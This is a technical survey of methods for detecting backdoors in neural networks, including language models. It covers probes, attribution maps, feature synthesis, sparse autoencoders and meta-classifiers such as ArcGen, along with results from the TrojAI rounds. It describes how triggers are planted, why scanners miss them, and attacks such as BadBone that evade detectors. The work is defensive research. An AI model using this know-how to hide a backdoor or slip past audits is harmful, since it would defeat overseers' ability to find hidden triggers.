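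The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most probes reached their full performance by about the fourth of 32 layers. Picking the best layer using the same test data slightly inflated these scores.

The average combines two distinct groups. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the training data had placed the attacker's text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it had placed the text at a random later point. The team cut off each triggered prompt right after the trigger, where a model of the first kind is about to produce the attacker's text but a model of the second kind may not be, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a small change in how someone plants a backdoor had a large effect on how well a probe could find it.

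These probes needed labelled examples of the behaviour a scanner is meant to find. Finding a backdoor without labels is harder, and the same team could not isolate a backdoor feature using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler parts.

### Recent work

Several defences from 2026 still rely on poisoned data. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies spectral signatures to federated learning, where many participants train one model together without pooling their data. It flags examples whose unsquared projection on v is far above the average. But v and −v describe the same line, so the poisoned examples could just as well fall far below the average unless the software fixes the direction.

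In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) protect a small network that classifies internet traffic as benign or malicious. They cluster examples by how much each input feature contributes to the prediction, rather than by the activations. Many such networks behave like a linear formula near any one input, so a feature's contribution is its value times its gradient. If the trigger is a particular value of one feature, that feature should contribute about the same amount in every triggered example, so these examples should form a cluster.

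In experiments by Høyheim and colleagues, it was enough for 1% of the examples to contain the trigger. A person then has to inspect the suspicious feature, and the researchers say it takes expert knowledge to tell a planted backdoor from an accidental bias. The network had only about 10,500 weights and 121 input features, each with a definite meaning. The method may therefore not work on images, where a single pixel means little.

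BadActs, a 2024 defence for text models, compares each activation produced by incoming text with the normal range for clean text and pulls unusual values back into that range. It can therefore weaken a trigger that nobody has identified, as long as the trigger produces unusual activations.

In large language models, inputs that contain a backdoor trigger may not produce unusual activations. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, examined two models of about 7 billion parameters with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. Harmful prompts with the trigger produced activations very similar to those of harmless prompts, so a search for outliers would probably miss them.

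This is consistent with TrojAI's results. Li and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two whole lists of activations point in the same direction, while a probe needs only one direction in which they differ. In the weaker case above, the poisoned image (4, 7) and the clean image (3, 8) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but a probe can still tell them apart by the first unit.

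Li and colleagues' defence searches, without needing the trigger, for words that make the model treat harmful prompts like harmless ones. It then finds the units that matter most to this effect and removes them. On six models, altering 0.1% of the units cut attack success rates by more than 95% (from 60% to below 3%, for example), and the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average. This suggests that a small share of the units can be essential to a backdoor, although 0.1% of a large model is far more than the one or few units that ABS looks for. The search assumes that the attacker wants answers to harmful requests, so it would miss a backdoor that makes the model switch languages or insert a bug into code.

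## Why explanations of predictions do not settle the question

Unusual activations and small reconstructed triggers are indirect evidence of a backdoor. Finding out why the network made a prediction would give more direct evidence. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a yellow sticker, an explanation of that prediction should point to the sticker, and anyone can see that a sticker shouldn't matter.

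A scanner can rely on an explanation of a prediction only if the explanation meets three conditions. It must be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that actually produced the prediction. Someone must be able to understand it well enough to tell a good reason from a bad one. It must also cover inputs that nobody has tried, because the defender has no images with the trigger.

To show whether a network has a backdoor, an explanation must be accurate, be readable, and cover every input. The network's weights describe it accurately on every input, but nobody can read them. The rule "red octagons are stop signs" is readable and covers every input, but it is wrong about a network that also responds to stickers. An accurate, readable explanation of the prediction for one clean photograph doesn't cover photographs with the sticker.

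### How attribution maps work

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, the map is usually a heatmap. The simplest version is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

where S is the model's raw score for the class in question. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a linear function, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is just (w₁, w₂). For 3x₁ − x₂ the map is (3, −1) whatever the input.

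The effect of a small change can differ from the total contribution. Suppose a score rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, although x produced the whole score. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, corrects this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline x̄ to the actual input:

(x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 after that. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full contribution.

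Grad-CAM works on a late layer instead of the pixels. Each filter k in that layer produces a grid of activations Aᵏ, and each cell of the grid corresponds to a region of the image. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each grid, then combines the grids and drops negative values:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ)

Suppose one filter has α = 0.5 and an activation of 4 in the top right cell, and another has α = −1 and an activation of 3 in the top left. All other activations are 0. The map is then 2 in the top right and 0 everywhere else.

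### Filtering inputs with Grad-CAM

*SentiNet* uses these maps to check images as they reach a working model. It computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps the region where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. That region may include ordinary content, such as a face, along with the trigger, so SentiNet also computes maps for two other likely classes and subtracts the areas the maps share.

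SentiNet then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the model now assigns to the suspicious class. A trigger should work on most of them. A large region could also cause errors just by covering the objects, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents. It flags the input if the original region changes many predictions but the noise leaves the model confident. SentiNet learns what counts as normal from clean images alone.

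On a face-recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 triggered images that fooled the model, or 99.2%. On a backdoored traffic-sign network from the BadNets researchers, it caught 114 of 134, or 85%, and flagged 13% of clean images. SentiNet's developers attribute the difference to a coarser map, since the layer they used had a 12 by 12 grid in the traffic-sign network and 16 by 16 in the face-recognition network. Like any input filter, SentiNet needs an image that contains the trigger.

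### Why clean images can hide a trigger

Suppose a trigger sets two pixels, p and q, to full brightness, and one unit in the network computes max(0, 2p + 2q − 3). The network multiplies the unit's output by 20 and adds it to the "speed limit" score. In a clean photograph with p = q = 0.2, 2p + 2q − 3 is −2.2, so the unit outputs 0. Brightening either pixel slightly leaves the output at 0, so both pixels have a gradient of 0 through this unit. With the trigger present, p = q = 1, the unit outputs 1, and the gradient at each pixel is 40.

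Each map accurately reflects the computation on its own image, so a defender can compute any number of maps of clean images without seeing any sign of the trigger. Other kinds of map have the same problem. Grad-CAM multiplies by the activation, which is 0 on the clean image. Covering the two pixels doesn't change the score either, because the unit is already off.

A real backdoor may not be completely dormant, and *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) describes a scanner that depends on this. The scanner computes a gradient map of each clean image for every class, including those the model didn't predict. It ignores negative gradients because the aim is to find places that would increase the class's score. If the target class is sensitive to a patch in one corner, its maps should highlight that corner in every image, while the maps of other classes should vary with the content.

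The scanner combines the total size of the map, how abruptly it varies between neighbouring pixels, and how much the highlighted area changes from image to image. It flags classes with unusually low values, using the same kind of median test as Neural Cleanse. It identified the target class in all 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, while Neural Cleanse did so in 13. The scan took 54 seconds, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. It also detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image, which Neural Cleanse missed.

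These results show that gradients on clean images can carry information about a trigger, but not how often they do. Huang and colleagues list only one clean model for each of their two datasets, and the clean digit model scored 1.77, not far below the threshold of 2. They also weighted the three measurements differently for digits and traffic signs, and a user with a new dataset wouldn't know which weights to choose. In one traffic-sign model, only consistency between images found the target by itself, and it also flagged two classes that weren't targets. A backdoor like the two-pixel example would leave these maps unchanged on clean images.

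### Checking whether a map depends on the model

An attribution map may be wrong even when the trigger is in the image. People tend to trust a map that outlines the object, even though an edge detector, a simple program that uses no neural network, produces much the same picture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether attribution maps change when the model does, by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after.

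Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backprop, which removes negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, produced nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores became random almost at once, but a bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers. The method multiplies gradients by the input, which helps explain why the outline remained. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights are.

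A second test used networks that had memorised more than 95% of their shuffled training labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a zero looks like, yet Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the model, so a map computed for the wrong class could also pass. Later work kept the test but improved the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, so that the image's outline disappeared when the labels were random. Whether a method passes can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the same attribution method failed on one of the detectors compared. Researchers still use the test on new designs, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*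 (2025). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods can fail the test despite scoring well on other measures.

NeuronInspect's maps evidently differed enough between classes to identify the backdoor targets in its own experiments. But it removes negative gradients much as Guided Backprop does, which is a reason to run the randomisation test on it before relying on it elsewhere.

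### Using planted triggers to test the maps

The correct explanation of a prediction is usually hard to determine. A planted trigger solves this, because the researchers know which pixels caused the error. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) backdoored 36 ImageNet models and ran seven attribution methods on images containing the trigger.

The researchers drew a box around the region each map highlighted and divided its overlap with the trigger's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the left of the other, the overlap is 800 pixels, the total is 2,400 and the score is 0.33. They also restored the original pixels inside the highlighted box and checked whether the model returned to the correct class.

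The highest average overlap for any method on any model was 0.80, and most were far lower. Overlap can be low because the box covers much more than the trigger or because it covers too little of it. On a ResNet50 model with a small trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM's box covered the trigger and much more, so its overlap was only 0.16, but restoring the box corrected every prediction. Occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records how the model's score changes, had an overlap of 0.10 on a VGG16 model with large triggers in random positions, and restoring its box corrected only 9% of predictions.

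LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions on many partly covered copies of the image, was the best method overall at correcting predictions. But Lin and colleagues found that even a nearly perfect box could miss a few trigger pixels, which could still cause the error. Using a single box probably makes some maps look worse than they are, since one stray highlight far from the trigger enlarges the box.

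In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on two backdoored networks, using 100 images with patch triggers. Instead of using a box, they measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's location, pixel by pixel, and they included an edge detector for comparison. Ten of the 16 methods did no better than the edge detector on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently, even though every image already contained the trigger.

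### Building inputs that reveal the trigger

Feature synthesis is meant to cover inputs that nobody has collected. It constructs an image, often starting from noise, that makes the model predict a chosen class as strongly as possible. Trigger inversion is similar, but a scanner based on inversion only has to measure the result, while feature synthesis needs a person to recognise what the image shows.

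Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet model to test whether people could identify them from synthesized images. Some triggers were patches, some were everyday objects already present in the photographs, and some were styles that make the whole image look like, for example, jaguar fur. The researchers tested nine synthesis methods in surveys with 1,000 people. Each participant saw images that a method had generated for a backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options.

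With the best single method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so if everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. They were choosing from a list of options, which a real auditor would not have. A modified version of Neural Cleanse did poorly in this test, which fits the earlier finding that a reconstructed trigger can work without resembling the original.

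*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, improved on this and set a new record in the survey. The entry trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the model without resembling the target class. The table shows the planted triggers' success rates and the state of the evidence after the competition.

| Trigger type | Example | Attack success rate | Could people find it with help? |
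|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji makes the model predict "bullfrog" | 92–98% | Yes, all four |
| Object in the scene | Fork makes the model predict "cicada" | 31–43% | Yes, all four |
| Style | Jaguar fur makes the model predict "vizsla" (a dog) | 82–100% | Not reliably |

The strength of a backdoor didn't determine whether people could recognise it. Style triggers worked far more often than object triggers but were harder to identify, perhaps because a texture spread over an image is hard to depict as one recognisable thing.

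The contestants also had to name four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Using RFLA-Gen2 and *TextCAVs* (2024), their developers identified all four. TextCAVs translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the model's feature space, using a separate model that links text and images, so it needs no picture of a carrot. It then computes the dot product of v with the gradient of the class score, which measures how much a step towards "carrot" would raise that score.

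An image model may respond to many concepts legitimately, so TextCAVs also ran the same words through a clean ImageNet model and looked for the largest differences. That comparison helps a lot when a clean version of the model exists. The contestants also knew that the model had backdoors, and they evidently knew the target classes too, since the competition report lists only the triggers as secret. A scanner has to work without any of this information.

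Synthesis also finds weaknesses nobody planted, so even a readable explanation can lead to a false alarm. Casper and colleagues looked for natural image patches that would make an ordinary ImageNet classifier confuse similar classes. For all but one of 5,000 pairs of classes, they found a patch that fooled the classifier on at least one image.

### Features inside language models

Since then, some of this work has moved from pixels to the internal activations of language models. One unit often takes part in several unrelated computations, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few simpler parts, called features:

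x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ·dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is how active it is (never negative), b is a constant, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of the hⱼ at 0. Real SAEs have thousands of features, but an SAE with only three, with directions (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, −1) and b = 0, can write the activations x = (2, 4) as the first direction plus the second, leaving the third feature inactive.

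*LLM Forensics* trained SAEs on backdoored language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The triggers, three-word Latin phrases at the end of an English prompt, switch these models to French or German. For each feature, the paper compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random training text. It used the translation requests to exclude features that respond to any change of language.

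They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature in the last layer had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, which gives an F1 of 32%. It seems to indicate that the model is about to write French, whatever the reason.

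A high F1 shows that a feature occurs together with the trigger, not that it causes the model to switch language. To test for causation, the researchers set features to zero in triggered prompts and checked whether the language switch stopped. They also added a feature's direction to the activations of prompts without a trigger and checked whether the model switched language.

At layer 15 of the larger model, one feature in the attention output, which brings in information from other words, had an F1 of 1.0. Adding it produced French in only 1% of cases, and removing the features selected from that SAE didn't reduce the triggered switching. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, the best feature had an F1 of 0.9989. Removing the selected features there cut French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French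 89% of the time.

For the German trigger, removing residual-stream features at the same layer cut the switching from 92% to zero. But in separate tests across the layers, adding a feature never produced German in more than 1% of cases. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

A filter that checks incoming prompts needs only a good detector, even if that detector has no influence on the model's output. Explaining or removing the backdoor requires finding the features that cause the behaviour, and an F1 score doesn't identify them.

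### Auditing a model without the trigger

*LLM Forensics* also includes an experiment closer to real scanning. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, the researchers trained SAEs on text with every example of it removed. At layer 15, the best features still reached an F1 of 82% for French and 91% for German. Adding a single feature to ordinary prompts could produce French 91% of the time and German 93%.

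That is encouraging, but the F1 scores came from prompts with the trigger, so an auditor without it couldn't use them to choose among the thousands of features. The SAEs that produced the strong language features had also lost much of the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, triggered prompts produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. Training an SAE on clean text does little to make it represent a signal that never occurs there, so an explanation based on its features can leave out the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

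There is good evidence that interpretability is making progress. In 2023, many attribution maps were no better than an edge detector at locating a visible patch, whereas the 2026 study found features whose removal almost stopped a planted behaviour. Earlier analyses of the same language models, by Lasnier and colleagues and by Kulumba and colleagues, had already traced much of how the trigger produces the behaviour. For the French trigger in the larger model, early attention layers combine the trigger's words, the signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the last layer turns it into French. These explanations predict what happens when someone changes the network, and checking those predictions is a much stronger test than judging whether a heatmap looks convincing.

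The larger model also used some of the same features for both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers compared, while the smaller model had no shared features. If large models reuse features to recognise triggers, one known trigger might help an auditor find another. The evidence is weak, because both triggers were unusual Latin phrases, and the comparison texts were translation requests and ordinary training data. A feature that responds to rare Latin could have scored well.

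Scale is another obstacle. In the same study, SAEs didn't train reliably on a model with 24 billion parameters. Even for the 8-billion-parameter model, SAEs with 32,768 features at three places in each of 32 layers would give an auditor about 3.1 million features to examine. Clean text might never activate the feature that responds to the trigger, in which case the auditor would have no examples from which to work out its meaning.

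An auditor who checks which words a feature makes more likely can still miss a backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers redirect the model's ordinary language machinery rather than adding a separate mechanism. In a model built to write both English and French, a feature that promotes French words looks normal.

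## Why detectors fail on architectures they were not built for

Most of the scanners described so far look for a signature that researchers worked out in advance. A meta-classifier instead learns a signature from example models, some clean and some backdoored, and outputs the probability that a new model has a backdoor. Researchers don't have to understand how the backdoor works. But the learned signature may work only on models similar to the training examples, and a different architecture can make a model very unlike them.

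### How to build a meta-classifier

The defender first trains many models, often several hundred, about half of them with backdoors. The defender then describes each model by a list of numbers, called its features, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their features.

The features can come from the model's outputs. Two well-known methods, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) and Universal Litmus Patterns, send the same set of images, called queries, to every model and record the class probabilities. With ten queries and 43 traffic-sign classes, each model would yield 430 numbers. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that training adjusts the queries together with the classifier, so that clean and backdoored models respond to them as differently as possible. This requires gradients only from the defender's own models. The defender can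 then scan a new model by sending it the queries once, without access to its weights.

Other meta-classifiers examine a model's weights without running the model. In TrojAI, a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed simple statistics for each layer, such as its smallest, largest and average weight, and trained standard classifiers on them. Scanning all the models in the first malware round took about ten minutes. Reese and colleagues list ROC-AUC scores of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, reinforcement learning and text. In the other two rounds, the method scored 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on a later malware task.

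A meta-classifier doesn't produce a trigger to test, so its alarms are hard to confirm. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using weight analysis to flag suspicious models quickly and trigger inversion to check them.

### Why the features depend on the architecture

The simplest form of weight analysis puts all of a model's weights in one list and trains a linear classifier on it, with one coefficient per weight. A classifier trained on models with 11 million weights therefore can't score a model with 3 million. Replacing the weights with summary statistics for each layer makes the list much shorter, but a network with 18 layers still produces fewer statistics than one with 50, and the tenth layer may serve quite different functions in the two networks.

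Even two networks with the same architecture are hard to compare, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units with activations h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes 3h₁ − 2h₂. Swapping the two units, along with the weights 3 and −2, changes the order of the numbers in the model file but not what the network computes. A layer of 10 units has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Training from random weights produces one of them by chance, so the 500th weight in one model may be unrelated to the 500th in another.

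One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8), so their order no longer matters. But sorting also discards each weight's position. The table shows the ROC-AUC of a linear classifier with and without sorting. The first four rows use models from a 2022 public competition, and the last three use traffic-sign models from TrojAI. Vision transformers split an image into patches and use attention to relate them.

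| Models | Training usually began from | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Pretrained weights | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Pretrained weights | 1.00 | 0.80 |
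| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Pretrained weights | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped three of the four groups trained from random weights. Models adapted from the same pretrained network already have their units in the same order, so sorting them only loses information. The size of that loss is uncertain, because Reese and colleagues elsewhere report 0.99 for the sorted version on the whole TrojAI round. Still, whether sorting helps seems to depend on how the model was trained, which a buyer may not know.

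SRI's team tried to make a detector work on unseen architectures by having it ignore the order of both layers and units. The detector summarised each layer's weights and eigenvalues in 100-bin histograms. It scored 0.98 in a reinforcement-learning round but only 0.67 to 0.88 in four other rounds. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms may leave out too much, and that treating layers as interchangeable may be wrong. A version that examined the raw weights raised the score on a malware task from 0.67 to 0.80, but it needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

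Detection thresholds don't transfer well between architectures either. A team from the University of California San Diego looked at the weights that lead into each class in the final layer. A backdoored model has to assign any image with the trigger to the target class, so the positive weights leading into that class tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose these sums range from 9 to 12 for the clean classes of one architecture, and a target class reaches 16. A threshold of 14 works there, but it would cause false alarms on an architecture whose clean classes range from 8 to 18. Because the natural variation differs between architectures and datasets, the team recommends setting the threshold using a large collection of clean and backdoored models.

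A larger model also lets an attacker spread a backdoor across more weights. If a trigger has to add 5 points to a class score through inputs that are all equal to 1, the attacker can change ten weights by 0.5 each or 10,000 weights by 0.0005 each. The smaller changes are much harder to tell from ordinary variation. With the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed, ICSI's detection accuracy fell as models grew. Size may not be the only cause. A larger model produces more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others of similar size.

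Finally, the defender can plant only some of the possible backdoors in the training models, though a detector may still recognize others. In tests on networks of only three or five layers that classify pictures of clothing, a linear classifier trained on models with one trigger, such as a checkerboard, in the best case reached 0.99 on models with another, such as a watermark. More varied training sets also take a lot of computing time. Reese and colleagues report that even the simpler TrojAI models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a fast graphics processor, so 1,000 of them would take at least 5,000 hours. The accuracy of TopoTrigger, the SRI method that combines trigger inversion with a meta-classifier, rose by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

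### What happened between TrojAI rounds

TrojAI's test team checked whether scanners were too specialised by running them on rounds they were not built for, using the image-classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. A scanner from ARM and UCSD did well on the December models but poorly on the August and February ones. SRI's February scanner did well on its own round but not on the two earlier ones. Purdue's team improved over time, and some of its February scanners also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

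All three rounds involved the same task, which made them an easy test of transfer. But the team measured performance by cross-entropy, so a scanner with overconfident probabilities on the new round could score poorly even if it still ranked the models well.

The test team also looked for overfitting within the February round. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test models. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the test models. The submissions the test team examined did not do much better on the test set than on the models NIST had held back, so the team found no sign that scanners had been fitted to the test set.

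A scanner can handle several architectures if it was built for them. For the same February round, the test team trained a decision tree to imitate each of 14 scanners and used the trees to estimate which properties of a model affected each scanner's accuracy. Architecture shifted accuracy by only 0.54% on average. The scanners' developers had training models from that round, so this small effect may not hold for architectures that a scanner was not built for. The team also included only scanners with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and analysed about 300 models out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

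Moving a detector to another kind of task required much more work. The test team could not run an object-detection scanner on a text model, and Reese and colleagues say teams had to rework their methods substantially for each new domain. Even language tasks differ in the shape of their outputs. A model that classifies a whole sentence gives one set of scores, while a model that finds names in a text gives a set for every word.

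TABDet, a detector from SRI's team, makes these outputs comparable with quantile pooling, which reduces any number of scores to a fixed number of summary values. If those values are the minimum, median and maximum, the scores (1, 4, 9) and (1, 2, 4, 7, 9) both become (1, 4, 9). One classifier can then learn from models for sentence classification, question answering and finding names. Reese and colleagues report that TABDet detected backdoors better than methods made for a single task. This result doesn't show that TABDet would work on a fourth task.

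### Two object-detection rounds

The linear weight classifier scored 0.96 in the August 2022 object-detection round but 0.52, about chance, in the February 2023 round. ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers, scored 0.95 and 0.93 in the same rounds. Reese and colleagues point out that the August round favoured meta-classifiers because it had two architectures and one dataset, while the February round used various datasets and architectures.

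The teams received training models from each round, so the February score doesn't measure transfer to an unseen architecture. The classifier failed even on models of the same kinds as its training examples. Architecture is only one possible explanation for the failure. The teams had 144 training models for two architectures in August and 121 for three in February, which is 72 and about 40 per architecture if they were evenly divided. The February models also had more varied triggers.

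ICSI's layer statistics scored 0.75 in February, so the weights did contain some evidence of the backdoors. Extracting it took about 34 hours of computing for the round, compared with ten minutes for the first malware round. SRI's team reached 0.76 with a different kind of feature, a table of how often adding candidate triggers made the model classify objects of each class as each other class. This suggests that a meta-classifier can work better on varied models if its features describe what the models do. ODSCAN still did far better than either.

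### How ArcGen tries to remove the architecture

MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns use a model's outputs, which have the same length for every architecture with the same number of classes. But different architectures can produce very different outputs for the same query. Yang and colleagues found that the features from different architectures formed separate groups, even when the models had learned the same task. A classifier trained on some of these groups has not learned where clean and backdoored models lie in a new one.

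Their method, ArcGen, is meant to make the groups overlap. The defender starts by training 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures. The triggers vary randomly in pattern, size and transparency, and the defender plants the same ones in all three architectures. At about 15 minutes per model, training all 1,536 takes 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

Each model then receives the queries, and a small two-layer network converts its output probabilities into features. These two layers are called alignment layers. One classifier uses the features to judge whether the model has a backdoor, while a second classifier, the discriminator, tries to work out the model's architecture. Training adjusts the queries and the alignment layers to minimise

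L(backdoor) − λ · L(architecture)

where each L is the loss of one classifier and λ is 1 by default. The minus sign rewards features that help the first classifier and confuse the second. With three equally common architectures, the discriminator's loss is about 0.01 if it is 99% sure of the right one, and 1.10 if it can only guess. The discriminator keeps training too, so the features have to lose their information about the architecture instead of just fooling one fixed opponent.

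Every five passes through the training models, ArcGen also moves closer together the features of models that have the same trigger and target class but different architectures. Another step sets randomly chosen weights in the training models to zero to imitate a wider range of architectures.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for traffic-sign models with patch triggers. All three detectors trained on the first three architectures only.

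| Architecture | Used in training | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

MNTD dropped to near chance on all three new architectures. Universal Litmus Patterns did worse than chance on EfficientNetB0. ArcGen's largest improvement over MNTD was with a blended trigger on MobileNetV2, where ROC-AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.97.

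The alignment layers were essential. When Yang and colleagues moved them into the backdoor classifier, so that the discriminator received the raw outputs, ArcGen's overall score for patch triggers fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Removing both the discriminator's influence and the matching of models with the same trigger lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.74.

ArcGen also worked fairly well on vision transformers after training only on convolutional networks. It scored 0.80 to 0.88 on three of them, using ten ImageNet classes and patch triggers. This is probably the best evidence that it transfers to new architectures, because transformers process images so differently from convolutional networks. Another test changed the data as well as some of the architectures, with the training models and the suspect models classifying different sets of ten ImageNet classes. ArcGen scored 0.76 overall for patch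 triggers and 0.74 for blended triggers, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for MNTD.

EfficientNetB0 was also ArcGen's worst architecture for patches on CIFAR-10, at 0.75, although Yang and colleagues call the weak result on it an isolated case. The score on EfficientNetB0 depends strongly on which architectures the defender trains on. For traffic signs, training on the simple network and SENet18 gave 0.49, while training on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave 0.83. Adding SENet18 to the second pair raised the score to 0.90, but adding the simple network as well lowered it to 0.73. Yang and colleagues leave the cause to future work, and a defender who doesn't know the suspect model's architecture has no obvious way to pick the right combination.

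Using one threshold for many architectures requires scores that are comparable between them, which a high ROC-AUC on each architecture doesn't guarantee. Suppose a backdoored model scores 0.4 and a clean one 0.2 in one architecture, while in another they score 0.8 and 0.6. The ROC-AUC is 1.0 within each architecture but only 0.75 for all four models together. Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-10, where ArcGen's six separate ROC-AUCs for patches average 0.88 but its overall ROC-AUC is 0.80.

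ArcGen requires a fixed number of classes, so defenders have to retrain a ten-class detector before it can scan models with 43 classes. They also need enough suitable data to train all the example models. An attacker who knows the detector can retrain a backdoored model to resemble a clean one. This lowered ArcGen's scores, though they remained better than MNTD's under the same kinds of attack.

### Scanners that do not learn from other models

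A scanner can depend on architecture even if it never trains on example models. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, MM-BD, which looks for a class with an unusually large margin, scored 0.94 on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, but 0.45 on EfficientNetB0 and 0.47 to 0.53 on the three vision transformers. Neural Cleanse also missed simple triggers in several deep networks. These methods depend on how an architecture shapes the model's scores or the search for a trigger, and their developers tested them on a limited range of models.

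A new attack can make detection results even less predictable. BadBone plants a backdoor in a pretrained image model. The backdoor activates only after a user adapts the model by prompt learning, a lightweight way of customising it, and an input contains the trigger. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD detected the larger models, which were BiT-M-RN50s, but missed most of the ResNet models. Because the attack was also new, the test doesn't show how much of that difference comes from architecture.

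### A detector that kept working in new environments

Some meta-classifiers do transfer well. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. TrojAI used simulated worlds containing lava, which a normal agent learns to avoid. SRI's detector computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the agent's observation would alter its preference for each action and its estimate of future reward. A normal agent has some negative gradients for moving into the lava, and these are missing in the backdoored agent that Reese and colleagues show.

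The detector collects these gradients for a set of ordinary situations, without needing the trigger. A meta-classifier learns from agents already known to be clean or backdoored. The detector reached 99% ROC-AUC on the first set of worlds in July 2023, and 98% on new, randomised worlds the following month without any tuning.

This result tests transfer to new environments, not to new architectures. Both rounds used two architectures, and the agents had much the same task in each. The signature probably transferred because it concerns treating lava as bad, which every agent has to learn in these worlds. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an image classifier that can have any set of classes.

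### Comparing a model with its original weights

A defender who has the original version of a suspect model can compare the two directly. Both have the same architecture, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) keeps the units in the same order, so each weight has an exact counterpart. The defender therefore doesn't need hundreds of example models.

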